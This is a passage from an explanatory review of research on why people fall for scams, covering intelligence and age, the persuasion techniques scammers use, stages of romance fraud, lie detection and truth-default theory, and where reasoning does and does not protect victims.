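Older people's test scores reflect both lifelong ability and decline, so the effect of intelligence is easier to isolate in younger adults. Walzak (2023) tested the working memory, attention, arithmetic, speed, vocabulary and self-control of 76 people aged 17 to 35 and 46 aged 59 to 96. The study, *Fraud Susceptibility Across Adulthood*, was a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Participants also saw or heard real advertisements, emails and voice messages, some of them fraudulent. For each one, they rated how likely they were to take up the offer and judged whether it was deceptive.

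At first, people with higher cognitive scores were less interested in the fraudulent offers (standardised coefficient −0.20) and better at telling them from genuine ones (0.22). If −0.20 were a simple correlation, about 36 percent of the most susceptible tenth would still be above the median in cognition. Boyle and colleagues found a similar but stronger link.

The link with cognitive ability disappeared when Walzak accounted for other characteristics, including trust, how long people took to decide, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and feel). People who were better at reading emotions were less drawn to the fraudulent offers, and those who were better at working out beliefs and intentions were better at telling the offers apart.

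Cognitive ability may still have an effect. If it helps people read a scammer's intentions, an analysis that compares people with equal theory of mind will hide part of its benefit. With only 122 participants, Walzak could not easily separate the effects of such closely related abilities.

The older group in the thesis identified more offers correctly than the younger group, 72 percent compared with 59 percent, but they were more inclined to call any offer fraudulent. Older people with more education were much less interested in the fraudulent offers, a correlation of −0.58. This result comes from only 46 people, but it is far stronger than the −0.13 in Chicago and in the opposite direction from the American survey's result. Walzak left education out of the main analysis because most of the younger group were undergraduates who had not had time to gain further qualifications.

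Research on gullibility also suggests that social skills matter. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Alessandra Teunisse describes a questionnaire on which people rate their own gullibility, with items such as "If anyone is likely to fall for a scam, it's me." People with higher scores tended to have lower social intelligence, the ability to read social cues and predict other people's intentions, but not lower general intelligence. They also found examples of scam emails more persuasive and said they would be more likely to reply.

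Teunisse opens with the case of an English chartered surveyor and university graduate who received an email in 2007 about a £2.7 million prize in the Spanish lottery. Over two years, he paid £50,000 of his own money in fees and persuaded at least thirteen people in his village to lend him more, in loans of £10,000 to £400,000. He was eventually jailed for fraud. His profession makes low general intelligence an unlikely explanation, but this one case cannot show whether he lacked social intelligence.

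The agreement between gullibility scores and ratings of scam emails is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people who believe they are easily fooled will probably say so on both measures. Walzak avoided part of this problem by testing theory of mind directly, but both researchers asked people what they would do instead of observing them during a real scam.

### Why the findings differ

Age explains some of the disagreement. Among people in their eighties, a low score often reflects the early stages of a disease, while among students it mostly reflects lasting differences in ability. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* cites a study of older adults in which people with weaker executive functioning, the ability to plan and control one's thinking, were worse at detecting deception. The link was strongest in those aged 80 and over. Participants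 in the Health and Retirement Study were about 63 on average when they took the cognitive test, some twenty years younger than the Rush participants. The fraud questionnaire also excluded people too impaired to answer for themselves, and so missed some of the people for whom cognition should matter most.

The two projects also measured cognition differently. In the Chicago project, the speed of decline predicted susceptibility better than the starting score did. DeLiema and colleagues used a single score from years before the fraud questionnaire, so they could not have detected an effect of decline. If someone scored well in 2002, declined rapidly and lost money in 2007, the analysis would have counted them as a victim with good cognition. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding that decline raises risk.

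Questionnaires may exaggerate the benefit of intelligence, because an able person can recognise the sensible answer to a question about offers that are too good to be true, then ignore it when a tempting offer arrives. In the Rush experiment, people who doubted the caller differed only slightly in cognition from people who did not. Shang and colleagues describe a related argument from the psychologist Michael Ross and others, who note that older people are worse than younger people at remembering to carry out planned tasks in the laboratory but better at it in daily life. Weaker test performance need not make somebody easier to defraud if experience or caution compensates for it.

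Surveys of past fraud have the opposite problem and may hide a benefit if some groups report fraud more readily than others. Suppose 10 percent of both graduates and non-graduates lose money to fraud, but 60 percent of the graduate victims mention it in a survey and only 40 percent of the other victims do. The survey would show fraud rates of 6 percent for graduates and 4 percent for everyone else. Nobody has shown that reporting differs by this much, but a smaller difference could account for the weak link between education and fraud in the American data.

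Exposure can also cancel out the benefit of intelligence. If intelligent people were 30 percent less likely to fall for any given scam but encountered 50 percent more scams, their overall risk would be slightly higher than other people's (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Intelligence would protect them in each encounter, but a survey of losses would show no benefit. Greater exposure might explain why frequent internet users in the Netherlands were at greater risk.

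Most of the surveys also combine very different scams. DeLiema and colleagues cite earlier research in which victims of investment fraud tended to be men with more education and higher incomes, while victims of prize scams tended to be single women with less education and lower incomes. In another study they cite, investment fraud victims outscored non-victims on financial literacy questions. When researchers group all these people together as fraud victims, the opposite patterns can cancel out, so education seems to make little difference even though it may matter for each type of scam.

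### How far "regardless of intelligence" is true

People at every level of intelligence can fall for scams, but the evidence from older adults suggests that the risk differs with intelligence. In the worked example, an estimated 29 percent of the most susceptible tenth are above the median in cognition. That figure would be 50 percent if cognition made no difference and zero if above-median cognition gave complete protection, so the estimate is somewhat closer to no difference. Even so, a person below the median would be more than twice as likely as a person above it to belong to the most susceptible tenth.

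These figures come from people in their eighties who answered a questionnaire, and they probably overstate how much lifelong intelligence protects a healthy adult of working age. For younger adults, Walzak's results are consistent with a small benefit, which may come largely from being able to read other people. The Dutch survey makes a large benefit harder to believe, but neither study measured how often people with different levels of intelligence paid money to the same scammer.

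## How do scammers get people to comply?

Cognitive ability explains only a small part of the difference between people who fall for scams and people who don't, so researchers have also studied what scammers do. *The psychology of scams* (2009) is the most detailed of these studies, written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British consumer regulator. They treated falling for a scam as an error of judgement, and looked at which errors scammers try to cause and which ones victims make.

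### Falling for a scam as an error of judgement

Nobody has time to weigh every offer against all the evidence, so people rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. For example, it is usually sensible to follow instructions from a bank, help a friend in trouble or finish something already begun. But a rule of thumb fails when the circumstances that make it reliable are missing, such as when the instructions come from a scammer posing as the bank.

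On this view, victims use the same mental shortcuts that serve them well elsewhere. Some of the people the Exeter researchers interviewed had built successful careers in business or the professions. But the theory explains little until someone identifies the errors, and the researchers admit that the label alone is "vacuous". They began with 17 candidate errors from earlier work in psychology. Nine were motivational, meaning that a desire or feeling distorts the decision, and eight were cognitive, meaning that the person's beliefs or reasoning go wrong.

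To narrow the list, the researchers first interviewed 30 people and analysed the accounts of the 25 who had lost money. They had paid for things like fake lottery prizes, home-working schemes, slimming products and racing tips, but none had fallen for a classic advance-fee letter.

The researchers then used text-mining software to find the most frequent words in 583 scam communications, mainly letters, including 62 advance-fee letters and emails. Two people sorted the words into concepts. Words that invited a small step towards the scammer appeared in 98 percent of the documents. Words about the size of the prize, about trust and security, and about scarcity each appeared in 97 percent, and emotional triggers in 93 percent. Words about losing out by failing to act appeared in 64 percent.

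Finally, the researchers used questionnaires to compare victims with other people. Volunteers on a university research panel returned 103 usable forms, and households in two Somerset towns returned 116. Respondents thought of a scam they had received or answered, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about it. Victims and near victims agreed more than non-victims did, although their average scores were almost all below 5. No single kind of error separated the groups better than the others, so the researchers suggested that victims are more open to persuasion in general.

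The questions make that conclusion doubtful. One statement was "I responded to the scam in order to feel better", and a person who had not responded could hardly agree with it. Someone who saw through a letter at once will deny that it had a strong authority behind it, however readily they obey real officials. The questionnaires therefore partly measured whether people had believed a scam, not just what made them believe it. The two surveys also included only about 23 victims, too few to rank the errors.

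### What each process does to a decision

Signs of authority let readers judge an offer by whether the sender looks respectable, which is easier than working out whether the offer is genuine. The sweepstake letters in the sample had so many seals, barcodes and serial numbers that the researchers thought anybody familiar with real official letters would be suspicious. In an earlier survey that the Office of Fair Trading report cites, 32 percent of victims said they had responded because the marketing looked legitimate and professional, while 13 percent blamed excitement about a good deal or a prize. Apparent legitimacy also makes the risk seem smaller. Several interviewees assumed that the law would protect them, or that having the sender's address meant they could complain if the money never came.

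Strong emotion narrows attention. The Exeter researchers drew on a theory that people who badly want what a message offers concentrate on the reward and miss the signs of fraud. Scammers also exploit emotions other than greed. The fake clairvoyants in the sample threatened misfortune, and sellers of miracle cures offered relief from pain. Advance-fee letters often featured an orphan or a dying sender to make readers feel obliged to help. Some scams need much less emotion. Certain home-working schemes attracted people by promising only £1.30 per envelope, which sounded like ordinary pay.

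Scarcity and urgency could work by making an offer seem more valuable or by leaving less time to check it. The evidence that they make offers seem more valuable is mixed. In one experiment, people found cookies most desirable when high demand had made them scarce, but another study found that scarcity was associated with preference only for popular goods whose supply was genuinely limited. The interviews offer more support for time pressure. One victim said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it." Another interviewee was worn down by repeated messages, having deleted the same one every other day for a long time before answering it out of curiosity.

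A huge reward changes what the victim compares. The researchers use the term "phantom fixation" for a preoccupation with an imagined prize, beside which the fee looks trivial. One interviewee sent £12 to claim a prize of about £5,800, even though he told himself he would never get it. Ignoring everything but the money, the payment is a good bet if

P(prize is real) > fee ÷ prize = 12 ÷ 5,800 ≈ 0.2%

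He could therefore have been 99 percent sure that the offer was a scam and still have thought it worth £12. The arithmetic is sound, but the true probability of winning was zero. A scammer can also name any sum at no extra cost, so a larger prize should make the recipient more suspicious. Instead, people begin to imagine spending the money. Another victim said such a sum "gives you dreams, and you don't want them taken from you", and by that point refusing to pay feels like a loss.

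Small steps create commitment because people like to act consistently with what they have already done. The first step may cost nothing, such as returning a form or ringing a number. One interviewee would have rejected a cold call, but had signed up for the scheme voluntarily and then spent two or three months getting answers to questions. A victim of a fake clairvoyant paid £20, then £30, then £40.

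Once a victim has paid, the sunk cost effect adds to the pressure. Suppose someone has paid £1,500 and the scammer asks for another £200. The £1,500 is gone whatever they decide, so they should consider only what the £200 will bring. But if they stop, they have to accept that they wasted the £1,500, and paying again lets them put that off.

Isolation keeps victims from talking to friends and relatives, who are best placed to object because they have not spent weeks hoping for the prize. Advance-fee letters typically included requests for confidentiality. Some other scams replaced outside opinions with testimonials from invented customers. But many interviewees had chosen to keep quiet themselves, including a woman who did not tell her husband because she "didn't want him sticking his oar in". The researchers suspect that such people half knew the offer was false and did not want to hear it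 confirmed. This would help explain why so few of the Victorian victims had discussed the payment with anyone beforehand.

### Trust before money in romance scams

A scammer who writes a letter has a page or two to persuade a stranger. A romance scammer can spend months building a relationship first, so the request seems to come from someone the victim loves. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, divided this process into seven stages after interviewing 20 people, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had believed in the relationship but paid nothing.

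| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Motivation | The person hopes to find an ideal partner. |
| 2. Profile | They come across an invented person who seems to fit. |
| 3. Grooming | Frequent, intimate messages build trust. |
| 4. The sting | The scammer asks for money, either in a small request or because of a sudden crisis. |
| 5. Continuation | Requests continue until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth. |
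| 6. Sexual abuse | In a few cases, the scammer persuades the victim to perform sexual acts on camera. |
| 7. Re-victimisation | The victim returns to the same scammer or falls for another. |

Not all victims go through every stage. Most who reached the seventh stage had skipped the sixth. If a scammer's first request failed, the scammer could return to grooming and try again later.

Written messages suit the third stage well. People who meet on dating sites usually try to see each other within weeks, but a scammer who claims to work abroad has an excuse to keep writing instead. Victims exchanged messages morning and evening, reread old ones, and shared secrets they had never told previous partners. Whitty explains this with the theory of "hyperpersonal" relationships. People can become closer online than they would in person because the writer chooses which qualities to show and the reader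 idealizes the rest.

By the time a scammer asks for money, the victim judges the request in light of their relationship. A future husband who needs hospital fees seems to deserve help in a way a stranger wouldn't, and refusing him may mean losing him. One woman had known a scammer for about a month, and he had never asked her for anything, when he announced a crisis. She sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. In most of the cases, scammers began with smaller requests, but hers shows that trust can sometimes make those unnecessary.

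Another interviewee ended contact with one scammer after two weeks, when the person claimed to be in Nigeria and in need of money. At the time of the interview, he still believed a second scammer, who said she lived in Romania and had waited over a year before asking him for anything. The comparison is useful because his intelligence and knowledge of scams were the same in both cases, although one man's experience cannot establish how much the delay mattered.

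Many of the romance victims were deeply in love but still asked for proof, which the scammers supplied as boarding passes, official letters and local news. This also conflicts with the idea that strong emotion stops people from looking at evidence. Whitty thinks that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, explains their behaviour better. People can reduce the discomfort by explaining away the belief they like less. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, which reminded her of Nigerian email scams. When she questioned him, the scammer said that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work, and she accepted the explanation. Most of the interviewees had also dismissed a warning from a friend or relative that the relationship was a fraud.

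The stage model describes these cases well but is hard to test. Many people on dating sites hope to find an ideal partner, so the first stage does little to identify future victims. Whitty also says that victims paid if the scammer had groomed them successfully, but offers no way to tell whether grooming succeeded except by whether the person paid. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure trust before the first request, then compare people who paid with those who did not.

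### Grooming and coercive control

Whitty takes the word "grooming" from research on child sexual abuse, where it means befriending a child to gain the trust that makes later abuse possible. She sees the same planning in romance scams. The scammer offers what feels like a safe place to confide, learns the victim's fears and hopes, and hides the real purpose until the victim is likely to comply. The comparison has limits, since adults can make their own financial decisions and children cannot consent to abuse. But it explains why a request that looks absurd to an outsider may not look absurd to a victim who has received months of affectionate messages.

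Some of what happens after the first payment also resembles coercive control, a pattern of domestic abuse in which one partner dominates the other through threats, isolation and dependence. In Whitty's interviews, scammers became angry or threatened to find someone else when victims hesitated. One broke up with a woman called Pam, who wrote to object and sent the money once they were back together. Several victims had given up other activities and spent much of the day waiting for messages.

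A scammer on another continent has less power than an abuser in the same house, and in most of these cases the scammer's control depended on the victim continuing to believe in the relationship. But some scammers recorded the sexual acts in the sixth stage and threatened to send the video to the victim's family and employer. The confidence scam has then become extortion, because a victim who pays to keep the video private no longer needs to trust the scammer.

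### Do the techniques actually work?

Most of the evidence so far comes from victims who explained their decisions after learning they had lost their money. Hindsight can make a deadline or an official seal seem more important than it was at the time. People also choose explanations they find easier to accept, and the Exeter interviewees described similar motives either as greed or as a desperate need for money. Whitty's participants had similar reasons to remember selectively.

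Scam letters don't depend on anyone's memory, but they show only what scammers write, and scammers may copy one another or imitate legitimate marketing. The Office of Fair Trading report includes no comparison with honest advertisements, so a technique found in 97 percent of scam letters might be nearly as common in ordinary junk mail. The researchers warn against reading too much into practical details, since every scammer has to tell people how to reply and pay.

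The researchers were nevertheless struck by how closely the concepts in the letters matched those in the interviews. Part of this match comes from the method, which counted words such as "ring" and "letter" in the interviews as signs of behavioural commitment, and "company" and "information" as signs of trust. Anyone describing a postal scam is likely to use these words, whether or not they felt committed or trusting.

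Techniques that scammers use often may have little effect on readers. In more than half a million Nigerian-style scam emails, the language of trust was more common when the promised award was larger or the sender claimed to be in Africa, as one would expect if scammers used it deliberately. But when researchers tested such language on readers, it barely changed how they perceived the letters. In the Exeter researchers' mail experiment, official symbols and emotional triggers had no consistent effect on people's stated willingness to respond.

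These results are evidence against assuming that a technique works because scammers use it often, but they do not show that trust is unimportant. Asking a stranger for trust in an email is very different from earning it over months. An effect that is hard to detect in an experiment could also be valuable to a scammer. Wording that raised the response rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would double the scammer's replies but barely change the average reader's opinion of the letter.

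If this account is right, people who are generally more responsive to a technique should also be more likely to comply with scams. To test this, Modic and Lea, in *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion*, developed a 12-item questionnaire measuring trust in authority, susceptibility to social influence, need for consistency and lack of self-control. In their first survey, of 284 students, each extra point on the seven-point scale for lack of self-control was associated with 54 percent higher odds of having ever lost money to a scam. Trust in authority and susceptibility to social influence did not reliably predict either losing money or giving away personal information.

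In a second survey, of 429 people recruited online, social influence and lack of self-control both predicted responding to a dubious offer in the past three years. Each extra point of trust in authority was associated with 55 percent lower odds of responding, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Modic and Lea still interpret this as evidence that authority increases compliance. A simpler reading is that people who trust authorities also listen to official warnings, or that trusting real institutions is different from being fooled by a fake one.

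Both readings are uncertain because only 27 of the 343 people in that analysis had responded to an offer. In the same model, men's odds of responding were about 25 times women's, an implausible figure that suggests there were too few cases for the model's eight predictors. The finding that less educated people were more likely to respond is doubtful for the same reason. The consistency questions also covered being organised and punctual, which has little to do with whether someone would send a second payment to avoid losing the first.

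In the second survey, older respondents reported less trust in authority (a correlation with age of −0.30) and less susceptibility to social influence (−0.26). That does not fit the idea that people simply become more suggestible as they age, but only 13 percent of the respondents were over 40, so the survey provides little evidence about people in their seventies and eighties.

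## When does reasoning ability help against deception, and when does it fail?

A message can only persuade someone who has taken it in, and intelligent people take in more. In the 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire built a model of persuasion around this point. His model shows how intelligence could protect people from one scam and expose them to another, though he was not writing about fraud.

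### Understanding a message and yielding to it

McGuire divided persuasion into two steps:

P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Reception means paying attention to a message and understanding it, and yielding means then accepting what it says. Intelligent people are usually better at understanding messages, which raises reception, and at spotting weak arguments, which lowers yielding. The net effect depends on how hard the message is to follow.

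The figures below are invented. The simple message might be a text about a small parcel fee, and the complex one a pitch for trading currencies with borrowed money.

| Reader's ability | Yields, if they understand | Understand simple message | Influenced by it | Understand complex message | Influenced by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 20% | 6% |
| Middle | 20% | 97% | 19.4% | 60% | 12% |
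| High | 10% | 99% | 9.9% | 90% | 9% |

Almost everyone understands the simple message, and abler readers are less likely to yield to it, so risk falls steadily as ability rises. With the complex message, middle-ability readers are three times as likely as low-ability readers to understand it and only a third less likely to yield, so their risk is twice as high. Between middle and high ability, the likelihood of understanding rises by half but the likelihood of yielding halves, so risk falls again. Greater ability raises risk when it increases understanding by a larger factor than it reduces yielding.

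In 1992, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested these predictions with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. They found that more intelligent people were generally harder to influence, and that people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence, as in the last column of the table. If McGuire was right, the result for intelligence suggests that most participants could follow most of the messages, so the outcome depended on how readily they yielded.

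Scammers generally want their targets to understand them, so most scams should resemble the simple message, and intelligence should give some protection. Investment scams may be closer to the complex message. That would fit the earlier finding that their victims tend to be better educated, although educated people also have more money to invest. Ueno and colleagues also make an argument about reception when they suggest that people with severe cognitive decline may not understand an offer well enough to act on it.

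The model is still only a rough guide to fraud. Persuasion researchers usually measure changes of opinion, and participants risk nothing by changing their minds. A person can also comply without yielding in McGuire's sense, like the man who sent £12 for a prize he told himself he would never get.

### How well people detect lies

Hardly anyone is good at telling when somebody is lying, so this skill is unlikely to make intelligent people much harder to deceive. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged on the spot, without training or aids, whether others were lying. On average, they were right 54 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, since half of the statements in a typical experiment are lies.

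People recognised 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that the small advantage over guessing is not trivial by the standards of social psychology. It is little use to someone deciding whether to send money, though. Suppose a target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a stranger is lying, listens to the story and finds the stranger honest. At the average rates, the chance that the stranger is lying is still

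0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 0.61) ≈ 46%

A good impression should therefore have barely changed the target's mind.

Bond and DePaulo analysed individual scores and found little sign that some people are much better than average at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scores were around 75 percent, no higher than luck alone would have produced. If a thousand people each guessed the results of 40 coin tosses, the best of them would probably get about 30 right, which is also 75 percent. People with experience of judging lies did no better than people without it. If individuals differ so little in this skill, differences in intelligence cannot have much effect on it.

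Researchers have proposed that the results are poor either because people look for the wrong signs or because liars give too few reliable ones. The meta-analyses in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) favour the second explanation, which means that even an excellent reasoner would have little evidence to use. They also show that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59 across the samples). A scammer who writes confidently and answers every question gives the opposite impression.

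Fraud differs from these experiments in ways that could make detection easier or harder. A victim may have months to notice inconsistencies and can look things up. But a victim who knows the scammer only through text has no face or voice to judge, and the scammer has time to compose each reply.

### Why suspicion has to come first

People in these experiments know that some of the speakers are lying, because the researchers ask them to pick out the lies. People who receive ordinary messages rarely ask themselves whether they are being lied to. The communication researcher Timothy Levine started from this observation in his 2014 truth-default theory. He argues that people presume others are honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion. The trigger could be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts,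 or a warning from a third party.

Presuming honesty is sensible when lies are rare. If 1 message in 100 is a lie, a person who believes everything will be right 99 percent of the time. Someone who judged each message at the average success rates from the experiments would be right only about 61 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.61 + 0.01 × 0.47). But if a scammer's important claims are all false, the person who believes everything will be wrong about every one of them. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses Levine's theory to re-examine Bond and DePaulo's data, including the effect of making half of the statements lies.

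If Levine is right, someone who resists a scam by reasoning has to get through three steps:

P(resists) = P(becomes suspicious) × P(finds the flaw, once suspicious) × P(acts on it, once found)

Reasoning ability mainly affects whether a person who is already suspicious finds the flaw in a scam. Suppose an able person who becomes suspicious finds the flaw 90 percent of the time, a less able person finds it 45 percent of the time, and both act on what they find. If each has an 80 percent chance of becoming suspicious, the able person resists 72 percent of the time and the less able person 36 percent. If the chance of suspicion is only 5 percent, they resist 4.5 and 2.25 percent of the time. If neither ever becomes suspicious, both are deceived regardless of ability.

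Levine's theory may explain why romance scammers wait so long before asking for money, which hides their motive to lie, and why so many scammers ask for secrecy, which keeps others from warning the target. The theory fits these tactics well, but scammers may have arrived at them by trial and error, and we can't tell from the theory how often suspicion saves a target.

Even a warning does not always prompt good reasoning. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which researchers warned people that someone was about to try to persuade them. When the subject mattered to them, people prepared by strengthening their existing views and resisted the appeal. When the subject mattered less, the warning made them agree more, even before they heard the appeal.

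Strengthening your existing views protects you only if those views are correct. A victim who already trusts a scammer may see a daughter's warning as an attempt at persuasion to be resisted, and think of more reasons to believe the scammer. Wood and Quinn's evidence is about attitudes, so applying it to scam victims is an inference, but many of the romance scam victims Whitty interviewed had dismissed warnings from friends or relatives.

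### Victims who thought hard about the scam

The evidence from fraud itself is thinner and comes mostly from victims' own accounts. In the questionnaires that the Exeter psychologists ran for the Office of Fair Trading, victims reported putting more effort into understanding scam material than non-victims did, which seems to contradict the idea that victims fail to think.

The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against reading too much into it. Many non-victims throw a scam letter away immediately, while every victim was interested enough to respond. Suppose 100 people receive a letter. Eighty throw it away at once, and 20 study it for ten minutes, of whom ten pay. The victims spent ten minutes each on the letter, while the non-victims spent about one minute on average. Effort therefore looks like a strong risk factor, even though everyone who studied the letter spent the same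 amount of time on it.

It would be fairer to compare people who paid with people who read the material and were tempted but stopped. The first Exeter survey included about nine of these "near victims" and about eleven victims. The two groups gave similar answers to most questions, including those on effort. With so few people, this shows only that a large difference in effort is unlikely to have separated them. Hindsight may also have affected the victims' answers.

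The evidence people study may matter more than how long they study it. Even good reasoning leads to a false conclusion if the evidence comes from the scammer's own website, as it often did for the Australian victims. The Exeter researchers suspect that the victims they studied rarely spent their extra effort on the small print, which in some types of scam would have shown that the offer was not what it seemed.

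Many people avoid scams with almost no reasoning, because they recognise a letter as junk from its first line. An intelligence test would not necessarily identify these people.

### Knowledge and overconfidence

The Exeter researchers also report that victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam. People who played genuine lotteries and prize draws seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, and people who knew something about shares seemed more likely to fall for investment scams. The Office of Fair Trading report states this finding firmly in its summary but more cautiously in its conclusions, where the researchers say it comes from the interviews.

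The interviews cannot show that victims know more than average, because none of the scales the researchers report from the questionnaires measured what other people know. Exposure to scams is also a simpler explanation than knowledge. People who enter prize draws are more interested in prizes and probably on more mailing lists, so they will receive and read more fake prize letters, whether or not their knowledge makes them easier to fool.

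Still, the scam letters suggest how knowledge could backfire. Fake Spanish lotteries seem more plausible because Spain has famous real ones. Racing tipsters write for people who believe, as many gamblers do, that inside information can beat the bookmaker. Some tipsters also warn readers about bogus tipsters in their letters. A reader who knows the business is full of fraud may trust such a letter more because the writer agrees with them.

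Knowledge can also make people overconfident, so that they trust their own judgement more than its accuracy warrants. An overconfident person sees less need to check, and so may never use their reasoning ability. The Exeter researchers counted overconfidence about a particular subject among the most important reasoning errors they found, and Gamble and colleagues found that older American victims tended to overrate their financial knowledge. Neither group measured people's confidence in their ability to spot a liar, which could also matter.

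People may also misjudge what would tempt them. In research on advertising, they commonly rate others as easier to persuade than themselves. There was a hint of something similar in the Exeter mail experiment, in which researchers sent 10,000 people a mock prize letter. Half saw a note explaining the research before they saw the letter, and the other half saw the note only after opening the letter.

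Recipients who knew from the start that the letter was part of a study said a bigger prize would make them more likely to respond, but the size of the prize made no overall difference among those who saw the prize letter first. On reflection, people seem to expect the money to sway them more than it does. The evidence is weak because only about a tenth of each group returned the questionnaire, and even the second group had read the explanation before answering.

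An intelligent person may also avoid asking questions for fear of looking stupid. For the FINRA Foundation (2021), researchers interviewed 17 people about attempts to defraud them, ten of whom had lost money. They identified four "mental frames", or default ways of seeing the world, that seemed to affect the outcome:

- **Compliance:** whether people may question authority or must obey it.
- **Opportunity:** whether wealth comes from luck or from work and good decisions.
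- **Intelligence:** whether not knowing an answer is shameful or a reason to ask.
- **Order:** whether the world rewards good people and punishes bad ones.

The interviewers thought people were at greater risk if they felt that not knowing something lowered their status. This could matter a great deal for someone known for being clever, since asking a friend "does this look right to you?" would put that reputation at risk. But 17 interviews can only suggest such an effect.

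In *Exposed to Scams*, a later survey, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the same four frames in a larger group. In a pilot, their measure for the intelligence frame was unrelated to losing money to scams, and they dropped it from the main survey. The measure was a self-efficacy scale, which rates how well people think they can cope with difficulties. Someone can feel capable and still be happy to ask for help, so the pilot did not really test whether shame about not knowing puts people at risk.

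The main survey covered 3,087 American adults, 19 percent of whom reported losing money to a scam in the past year. Attitudes to authority made no difference. Among the quarter of people who most strongly believed that one person's gain is another's loss, 25 percent had been victims, compared with 14 percent of those who believed it least. The results for order contradicted the interviews. Belief in a just world was unrelated to losing money, while people who saw the world as unfair were more likely to have been victims. Being defrauded may well have led them to see the world that way.

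### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

People sometimes reason to support a conclusion they already want to reach rather than to find out what is true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A victim who does this can notice the right clues, ask good questions and still send money.

One man interviewed for the Office of Fair Trading report was told he had won a Spanish lottery but had to pay a charge first. He objected that, as far as he knew, lotteries did not tax winnings like this. The scammer replied that a resident of Spain would not have had to pay. The man didn't know Spanish law, found this plausible and paid about £780. He had doubts throughout. His sons told him that it was a known scam and showed him evidence, and the Spanish Embassy told him the same. He made two more payments and lost over £5,000 in total.

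This man spotted a problem with the story and consulted people unconnected to the scammer, who gave him the correct answer. He failed at the last step in the equation above, acting on the flaw he had found. The Exeter researchers suggest that he was chasing his losses. More intelligence would have helped only if it had made him more willing to accept the answer.

Another interviewee was sceptical about only part of a message. She laughed off before-and-after photographs in advertisements for slimming products, but was prepared to try a product when the letter came from a doctor at "Stockholm University". Rejecting the photographs may have made her feel she had been careful.

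People also reason correctly from a false assumption. DeLiema and colleagues describe a woman from the FINRA interviews who had invested in a fake research project. She told the scammers she was pregnant and expected a refund, because she believed nobody would cheat a pregnant woman. If that had been true, her investment would have been fairly safe.

DeLiema and colleagues suggest that people who prefer simple, certain answers are more likely to explain away a warning sign when they want an offer to be real. One result from their survey fits this idea. People who strongly agreed that the world is sometimes fair and sometimes unfair had a victimisation rate of 14 percent, against 23 percent for those who agreed least. But the survey did not record how anyone handled a warning sign, so the explanation is untested.

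Some experimental support comes from research outside fraud. The Exeter researchers cite work by Fischer and colleagues, who found that consumers tend to focus on information that supports a decision they have already begun to make, but do so less when prompted to think about what they might lose.

Reasoning ability might help victims explain away a scam's flaws. An able victim might, for example, think of a more convincing reason why a general would need money for a flight. Neither the Exeter nor the FINRA researchers tested this. Even if it happens, ability would increase the overall risk only if it helped people explain flaws away more than it helped them find flaws. The studies of older adults suggest that, if anything, ability reduces the overall risk.

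### Where reasoning does help

Reasoning helps most when people can check a scammer's claims without relying on the scammer. Some checks need only arithmetic. If a fake trading site displays gains of 1 percent a day, £1,000 should grow to about £37,800 in a year (1,000 × 1.01³⁶⁵), and anyone who could reliably earn that would not need a stranger's savings.

A little knowledge of probability would have helped with the racing tipsters. One victim, who lost about £6,000, had been impressed by a page of four or five winning bets from the previous year. But the tipster chose those bets after the races. If one bet in eight wins, a person who looks back over 40 bets will find about five winners without any skill. To judge the tipster's skill, the victim needed to know how many losing bets the tipster had left out.

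Other flaws are contradictions in the story. A person who never entered a lottery cannot have won it, and a lottery that owes someone a million euros could deduct its fee from the prize. The scammers told the Spanish lottery victim that a security company was holding the money in his name and that nobody could get it out. An answer like this can satisfy someone who doesn't know how real lotteries pay their winners, so noticing the contradiction helps most when the person can also find that out.

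Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) argue in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that people who can recall little about a subject find it hard to test an argument, so they judge it by superficial cues such as who is making it. Knowing how fake lotteries operate helps a person recognise one, but knowing only that Spain holds lotteries makes a fake prize more plausible. This may explain why knowledge appeared to increase the risk in the Exeter interviews.

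Fraud studies provide stronger evidence that knowing about scams protects people than that general reasoning does. In the Chicago experiment, awareness of scams distinguished the sceptics from the people who engaged without doubts more reliably than cognition did. In the survey that accompanied its interviews, the FINRA Foundation found that people who knew about common scams and scammers' tactics were less likely to lose money. Intelligence may help people acquire this knowledge, in which case some of the measured benefit of knowing about scams is due to intelligence.

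Intelligence may also help people understand a scammer's intentions. *Intelligence and Interpersonal Sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) combined 38 samples totaling 2,988 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between general intelligence and accuracy in reading other people. If both follow a normal distribution, about 56 percent of people with above-average intelligence would also be above average at reading others, compared with 44 percent of those with below-average intelligence. This fits Walzak's finding that theory of mind is linked to spotting fraudulent offers. But a scammer chooses which feelings and intentions to display, so a person can read those signals accurately and still be deceived.

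## How many people respond, and how do scammers find them?

A scammer who writes to a million people can make a profit if only a few of them pay. It is hard to measure how many people would pay, because the most direct experiment is to try to defraud them. Exeter psychologists working for the Office of Fair Trading considered posting imitation scams, counting the replies and returning any money, but decided this could cause offence or even harm.

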